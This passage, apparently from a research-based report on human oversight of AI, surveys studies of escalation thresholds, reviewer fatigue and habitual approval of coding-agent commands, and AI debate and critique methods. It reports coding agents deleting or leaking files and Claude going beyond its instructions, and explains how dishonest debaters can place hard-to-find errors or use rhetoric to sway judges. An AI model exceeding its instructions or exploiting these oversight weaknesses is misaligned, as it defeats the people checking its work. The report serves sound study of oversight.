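Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review this method requires. Their framework, READY, asks how many of an AI system's outputs people must review for the system and its reviewers together to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a threshold went to a clinician, at least on paper, so overall reliability was:

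$$R = c \times a + (1 - c) \times a_h$$

Here *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* is the accuracy of those verdicts, and *a_h* is the share of escalated cases that the reviewer gets right. The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A system passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached the target.

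Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, mainly because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values across all the cases, and the only policy that worked for it was to review every case.

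No clinician reviewed anything in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, which is generous for people without medical training. They calculated that reviewers would need to get at least 68% right for Sonnet 5 to pass and at least 81% for GPT-5.4.

Many errors also went unreviewed. In the more confident half of each system's verdicts, between 16% and 26% were wrong. Sonnet 5 met the target comfortably, with an estimated reliability of 85.6%, but at that level about 11% of all cases would have been errors that no reviewer saw. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, too, more than half of the AI's errors were in the group it was confident about.

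Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found the same weakness in an AI system that sorted software tools by what they can do, so that users could ban whole categories, such as tools that delete files. The system let through 14% of the tools that a user's ban should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence labels to a person lowered that share only to 11%, and raised the share of harmless tools held up from 4% to 7%.

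Raising the confidence threshold catches some of these errors but uses more of the review budget. The other remedy is to reserve some of the budget, perhaps 100 of the 500 monthly reviews, for random checks of outputs that the escalation rule would accept. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors found none in five months, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted decisions were wrong, provided the agents had not changed during that time. If the reviewer did find errors, the company would learn that its rule was missing problems such as the misread exclusion clause.

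If the five costly errors are spread evenly among the 500 largest claims, reviewing only the largest 400 to make room for random checks loses about €60,000 a month on average. The company should therefore check no more random claims than it needs for a useful estimate, but without these checks it has no direct way to find out how often its unreviewed decisions are wrong.

### Why people miss rare errors

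So far the hit rate has been a fixed number, but it tends to fall as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

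If reviewers of AI outputs behave similarly, a test in which half the outputs are wrong will overstate the share of errors they catch at work. A hit rate of 93% in such a test would imply that about 320 checks with no errors found are enough to rule out an error rate of 1%. At the 70% hit rate that Wolfe found for rare targets, it would take about 430.

*How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, suggests that people miss rare targets partly because they demand more evidence before reporting one and partly because they stop looking sooner. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the main change as a shift in the criterion (*c*) rather than in sensitivity (*d′*), so people mainly become more reluctant to object. Some reluctance is sensible when errors are rare, unless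 those errors are consequential. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

Researchers have also found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers, so expertise does not remove it. However, it may depend on people learning how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when participants were told after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them. Nearly all the evidence comes from people looking at images, so applying it to contracts or agents'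 logs is an inference.

#### Attempts to fix it

Most of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but they had to pick something in every image. The effect returned when researchers also asked whether the chosen item was actually a target.

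Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was interrupting the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers then tested the effect of adding 50 displays that always contained a T and showing students afterwards where it was. With these additions, students found a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without a detectable increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common.

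This is the same idea as planting errors among an AI's outputs. Airports already do something similar, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and sending screeners who miss too many for more training. But when Becker's participants had to look for both Ts and Os, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. So planting arithmetic mistakes among the insurer's claims might do little to help the manager notice a misread policy. Planted cases also may not be the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

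Changing rewards or feedback can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, although rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. In other experiments, people became more willing to report targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. An employer would struggle to keep up this deception for long, because reviewers who discovered it would stop believing their feedback.

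### Fatigue and the best number of escalations

Sending more outputs to a reviewer can also wear the reviewer out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing software or deleting files. An automated guard scores each action for risk and escalates those above a threshold. Turan assumed that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action follows this curve:

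$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\right)$$

Here *ℓ* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
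|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At first, escalating more actions improves safety because the guard lets fewer dangerous ones through on its own. Beyond a certain point, the reviewer's tiredness reduces safety more than the extra escalations improve it. In this simulation, escalating every action is always worse than escalating about two-thirds of them.

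Turan makes clear that the fatigue curve is an assumption, and the peak follows from it. Nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers, and the simulated reviewer never recovers after a break. The mix of actions is also unusual. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, whereas most of a real agent's actions are routine. The result is a good reason to measure how reviewers tire, but it doesn't justify copying the 64% setting.

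Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and had to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

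Performance declined with the number of requests, as in Turan's model, but it began near 17% instead of 100%. Most testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests, so fatigue can't have been the main problem. Rarity may have contributed, since each session contained only one planted command. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated check the default, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands.

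### Approving by habit

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most permission requests are probably safe. Plans may be wrong more often or invite more disagreement, but people may also think harder about one substantial decision than about the fiftieth small one.

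Many users stop reviewing requests altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report cases where nothing went wrong.

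Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an agent's changes at the end of a task. Their system holds the changes in a temporary area, lists which files the agent altered or deleted, and waits for the user to accept or discard the changes. The user then makes one decision about actual results instead of dozens about commands. Discarding changes can't undo a leak, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

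But fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Their answers were not automatic, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling.

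Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but they approved 67% of the requests about the seven actions. Overall, they blocked significantly fewer of these actions than the people who decided on everything.

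Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the fatigue model. It does show that people can approve too much for other reasons. The participants who wrote the rules may have assumed that the rules were protecting them, although Yan did not test this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

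Software that learns from past approvals could make such habits permanent. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had.

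Users can approve more requests automatically and still oversee an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which requires knowing enough to recognise problems. A claims manager might be able to do this after a few months, but a director who sees the agents' work once a quarter probably could not.

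Anthropic's automated check is an escalation rule. It allows most actions, blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. These are again confident errors, and the user never receives a request about them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

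## Critiques, debate and cross-examination before a lay judge

Finding a fault usually takes much longer than confirming one someone else has pointed out. A claims manager might need an hour to discover that an agent has misread a policy, but only a few minutes to check the clause once a critic names it. An overseer with little time could therefore leave the search to a rival rewarded for each real fault it finds.

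The rival can be another AI that critiques a finished answer or takes part in a *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI.

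An overseer without expertise still has to tell real faults from invented ones, and how well these methods work depends largely on how easy they make this.

### Written critiques

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. To test it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and write an explanation of each. They also asked the programmers to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries, which removed many of the easy ones.

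Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases. The paper's abstract describes this as a preference over human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes it as a preference over ChatGPT's.

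The critics also invented bugs, and longer critiques reported more real bugs and more invented ones. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often deleted its comments but seldom added new ones. Deleting the right comments requires enough knowledge to recognise an invented bug, so a claims manager who can't program might not improve a critique this way. The raters also had a description of the known bug, which no overseer has in ordinary work.

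A critic can also help choose what to review. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave such low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Part of the gap arises because CriticGPT had already picked out suspicious answers, which is useful to an overseer who can do only a limited number of reviews. The overseer would still have to recognise the roughly three-quarters of reported problems that were minor or unreal.

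OpenAI has since put AI critics into daily use. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to the company's own code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. These reactions measure whether developers found the comments useful, not how many bugs the model missed. The reviewer and the code-writing agent were parts of the same model, so they may miss the same bugs. Trębacz named developers' over-reliance on the reviewer as a new risk.

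The AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI reviews of research papers alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 49% thought the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

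### Checking one step out of a million

If a critic can list any number of faults, the overseer may have a lot to check. *Cross-examination* limits the critic to one alleged error.

Suppose an AI adds up a million insurance claims, writing down the running total after each one, and reports a total of €480 million. If the final figure is wrong, at least one of the additions is wrong. The rival picks one addition that it says is wrong, and the director checks only that one. The rival wins if the addition is wrong, and the first AI wins if it is correct.

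In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little a judge has to read in such a debate. They treat a computation as a circuit of small steps called gates. Each gate takes two bits (zeros or ones) and produces one bit by a fixed rule. For example, an AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Let Alice be an AI that claims the circuit's final output is 0, and let Bob be its rival. The contest has three stages:

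1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts this record or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's own record ends in 1, Bob can simply point to that.
3. The judge reads the number, looks up that gate's output and two inputs in the record, and applies the gate's rule.

Identifying one gate among *size* gates takes log₂(*size*) bits, and the output and two inputs add three more:

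$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2(\text{size}) + 3$$

A computation with about a million steps (2²⁰) therefore requires the judge to read 23 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds only one bit.

The method works because the judge knows the original inputs, so if every gate's output followed from its inputs, the final output would be correct. Bob can therefore point to a wrong gate if Alice lies about the final output, but not if she is honest.

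The same method can shorten a longer debate. Alice adds a record of the steps by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in that record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for any problem a debate can settle with an efficient judge, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits. They also show that a judge can't do much better, because when the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, or about 20 for a million input bits.

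These results assume that the judge checks the chosen step without error. The verdict depends entirely on that check, and the debaters influence which step is chosen. A dishonest Alice would put the error where the judge was least likely to recognise it, and a dishonest Bob would claim to find an error in a correct step that looked wrong. A judge who assesses 90% of randomly chosen steps correctly could therefore do much worse in a real debate.

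The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that an honest opponent can find the error, but two copies of one model may overlook the same mistake. Finally, the question has to break down into steps with fixed rules. This is possible for adding up claims but not for deciding whether a policy treats customers fairly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list open problems that include debaters with limited computing power, human value judgments and tests with real language models.

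### Errors the opponent cannot find

A dishonest debater may be able to write arguments with flaws the opponent can't locate. The AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, and they remain the main theoretical objection to debate.

Suppose Alice argues in 1,000 plausible steps that the insurer's claims agents are safe, and one step is false. Bob may have good reason to reject the conclusion, perhaps because the agents failed a test, but he may not know which step is false. If he picks a step at random, he has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the false one, so the judge will almost certainly see a sound step and side with Alice. The judge also cannot accept "there is an error somewhere" as an answer, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any sound argument.

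The running totals avoid this problem because Bob can easily check every line. The problem arises when checking a step is much harder than writing one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

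In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are true is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate was wrong, which would be hard if it had built the argument without knowing where the flaw was.

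But an honest argument with 1,000 true steps could receive the same estimates and look equally doubtful. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. A safety case that rests on several independent tests may be stable, but a long chain of steps that are all essential is not. A developer who wants to use this kind of debate would have to write stable safety cases.

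### Debates on contested claims

In many early experiments, judges answered questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Debate did better than consultancy in some of these, but a debater who can see the hidden text can win by quoting it. A director rarely faces a dispute that one quotation would settle, so later experiments without a hidden text are more relevant.

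In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about matters such as masks were true. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o cited sources and argued for three rounds, and the judges could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for the right answer half of the time. Judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim.

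| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the 4.7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups.

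Consultancy did badly because people followed the consultant even when it was wrong. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one changed their minds about half the time.

As Recchia and colleagues pointed out, however, overseers usually face an adviser that is mostly right, and that changes the comparison. The paper's detailed results imply that judges were right in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If the consultant were right with probability *p*, consultancy would match debate's 70% when:

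$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1 - p) = 0.70, \qquad p \approx 0.70$$

Consultancy would give higher overall accuracy than debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time and people responded to its advice as they did here. Debate could still be better at catching the consultant's errors, since people were right only 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong.

This depends on how well debate works on questions that the AI itself gets wrong, and the headline results don't separate those questions from the rest. On such questions, the debater defending the true answer would be arguing against what the model believes. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that this would make the debater less persuasive. Debate may therefore be weakest on the errors that overseers most need to catch.

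### Debates on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. One statement in each pair was true.

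In the main debate condition, participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. The five conditions together had 507 participants, who could not look anything up. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
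|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The consultant moved people towards the truth about as often as away from it, and made them more confident. Debate corrected many wrong answers and overturned few right ones.

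The debate group had more errors to correct because it started ten points lower, but this doesn't explain its improvement. If half of its members had started with the right answer and people had switched at the same rates, about 62% would have finished with it. The groups were so small, however, that chance could still explain the difference between the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8%.

Participants who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, gained the most from debate. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants with a true general belief improved from 62% to 70%. In another condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6%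 on the question they answered beforehand, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result looks weaker against the deference baseline. Without any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash about 93%, so a participant who accepted either model's answer would have done far better than the people who judged debates. The experiment shows that opposing arguments can move lay judges towards the truth, but it does not show that the judges became good enough to oversee such models.

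Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. An organisation therefore can't assume that debate will help a cheap AI judge just because it helps people.

#### Panels of judges

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. By majority vote, the panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting itself probably added only a few points, because three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time would be right about 62% of the time by majority vote.

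Other participants discussed the debate with each other for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one on each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Discussion sometimes made panels perform worse when all the members were AI models. Scores fell from 49.0% to 44.0% for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach agreement. Seven-member panels with a mix of models and assigned personalities improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they did not have to agree. Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the mix of models or the personalities made the difference.

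### When one side argues more cleverly

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one debater a rhetorical advantage, which nobody had done in those experiments. The debates were about four short detective stories. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants read the debate but not the story, and chose whom to blame.

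For most participants, one of the debaters used one of four devices:

- *Anchoring* ties later arguments to the facts that the debater presented first.
- *Fallacies* are errors of reasoning, such as offering only two explanations when there are others.
- *Jargon* puts ordinary facts into legal or technical language.
- *Verbosity* makes the same case at greater length, with an additional supporting reason.

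The culprit's accuser used each device in half of the manipulated debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own.

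The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the other. A developer that trains debaters to win would also be selecting arguments that move judges, so the test is still relevant to such training.

People who said they were familiar with a device followed it as often as everyone else. About 55% of people reported bias in the manipulated debates, but so did 49% of those whose debate had none, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.17.

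Participants who identified which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but were no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). That makes sense, because the debater using the device was just as likely to be right as the other debater. A warning to distrust polished arguments could make overseers reject more true ones as well as more false ones.

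People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. That debater always spoke first in the same two stories, which may have been easier, so the gap may not be the effect of speaking order that Liu and colleagues take it to be. An organisation that uses debate can avoid this problem by showing half of its judges the arguments in the opposite order, as Carro and colleagues did.

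Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the story of a stolen necklace, the figures were 85% and 25%. The key clue in that story was marks in a carpet, and many of the judges who missed it focused on a colonel's large pockets. Asking judges to look for physical evidence might help, but these judges chose their own reasons, and physical evidence was more prominent in some stories than in others.

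### Whether a confident judge is a better judge

An organisation might want to accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist. Carro's results support this idea. Overall, 61.3% of judges answered their question correctly after reading a debate about it. Among the 28% of judges whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. But in Liu's experiment, people who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

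The most likely reason for the disagreement is how the wrong answers were chosen. For each mystery, Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspect whom readers on a puzzle website had been most inclined to blame. An attractive wrong answer leads judges to make mistakes with confidence. In one story, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdict had chosen the culprit. One such story can greatly change the overall result when there are only four, whereas Carro and colleagues used 100 pairs of statements.

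Prior knowledge may also matter. Someone who remembers the supersonic airliner Concorde has good reason to feel confident about supersonic aircraft, whereas nobody could know anything about Liu's fictional crimes except what the debaters chose to mention.

The rhetorical devices could also explain part of the difference. The odds of choosing the side with the device rose by 19% for each extra point of confidence, although the evidence is weak. Because the devices supported both sides equally often, this effect would make confidence less informative about the truth, but it wouldn't explain why confident judges were usually wrong. Neither study tested these explanations, and Carro's 75% comes from only about 60 people.

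Rahman's judges fell somewhere in between. They were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy.

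An overseer's confidence is a poor basis for deciding which answers to escalate until someone has tested it on similar questions. The test should include wrong answers that people find convincing, because a confidence threshold would fail to escalate them.

### Opposing experts in court

Courts have long relied on opposing experts to expose each other's mistakes. *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested this with mock jurors who read a trial transcript. The researchers varied the quality of the defence expert's research. Some jurors read no reply from the prosecution, some read standard testimony from an opposing expert, and others read testimony from an opposing expert who criticised the defence expert's methods.

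Jurors who read testimony from an opposing expert, called by the prosecution, became more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at distinguishing sound research from flawed research. They were more likely to convict whether or not that expert had addressed the methods. In signal detection terms, the opposing testimony changed the jurors' criterion (*c*) without improving their sensitivity (*d′*).

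This matters for AI debate because an overseer who becomes suspicious of both sides may reject good outputs along with bad ones. Two other experiments also tested opposing arguments without a live exchange. In DeepMind's study, the opposing write-ups did not help fact-checkers, and in Recchia's study, arguments for both answers made people less confident in a model that was usually right.

Criticism can work better when it is specific. In Salerno's experiment, a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in weak research helped individual mock jurors side with the stronger expert. But Levett and Kovera's result shows that specific criticism doesn't always have this effect.

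One possible reason is that jurors often can't check the criticism. Suppose the prosecution's expert says that the facial-recognition software is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the defence's expert replies that the tests used much sharper images than the security video. If the court shows jurors both sets of images, they can check that reply by eye. But if the experts disagree about how to calculate the error rate, jurors still have to decide whom to believe, even though the experts may have narrowed the dispute to one step.

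## Review steps that help one person find errors

A claims manager checking an AI agent's decision usually has to find mistakes alone, without an opposing expert, human or AI, to point them out. The review method affects the manager's chances of finding them. The manager can form a view before reading the AI's answer, check that answer for a particular fault, and keep track of the evidence with notes or a checklist. The employer can plant known errors to measure how often the manager catches them using these steps.

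### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list it among the biases that make people poor overseers of AI agents, and argue that developers should add deliberate friction to the review. In medicine, such friction is called a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a pause before a diagnosis or a rule that the doctor must first exclude an alternative.

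In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. In one version, people gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately or offered no AI help.

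| Choosing which ingredient to replace | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Any of the three forcing steps | 67% | 27% | 57% |

The figures in the first column are approximate and derived from the other two columns. When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. This recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

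The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. In Swaroop's experiment with the sick aliens, which tested answering first more directly, people under time pressure who had to answer first over-relied on the AI less. A 30-second wait adds 20 minutes to a review of 40 files, whereas answering first takes as long as judging each file unaided.

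Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with a high and a low *need for cognition*, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing helped the first group more. That is true of complete answers, which required both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, complete answers rose from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. However, the two groups improved almost equally at choosing the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. People with a low need for cognition apparently noticed the AI's mistake nearly as often, but were worse at correcting it.

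On five-point scales, people in the study rated the forcing versions as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64), but not significantly less trustworthy or less pleasant to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) and other later papers cite the study as showing that the steps that work best are also the most frustrating, which is a stronger claim than these ratings support. People who liked and trusted the system more caught fewer of its errors, but this may reflect differences between people more than the effects of the designs.

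Forcing steps have not always reduced the influence of an AI's recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing steps failed to reduce that influence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. In another experiment it describes, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution.

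The results may be mixed because a pause can only bring out knowledge a person already has. Buçinca's participants, working without help, chose the right ingredient for 49% of the pictures the AI got wrong. Guessing would have given about 10%. Predicting violence is much harder. A juror asked for a first opinion on how often facial-recognition software errs would be guessing, and might then become attached to the guess.

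Before opening management's recommendation, an overseer like the insurer's director could write down which failure of the claims agents would do the most damage and what evidence would rule it out. This would be more useful than writing down an answer. Nobody seems to have tested this variant, but the next experiment shows why it might help.

### Testing for a particular fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each oversaw a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect in two, and had a hidden defect in two. The obvious defects made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem, while the code with hidden defects passed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing over the work.

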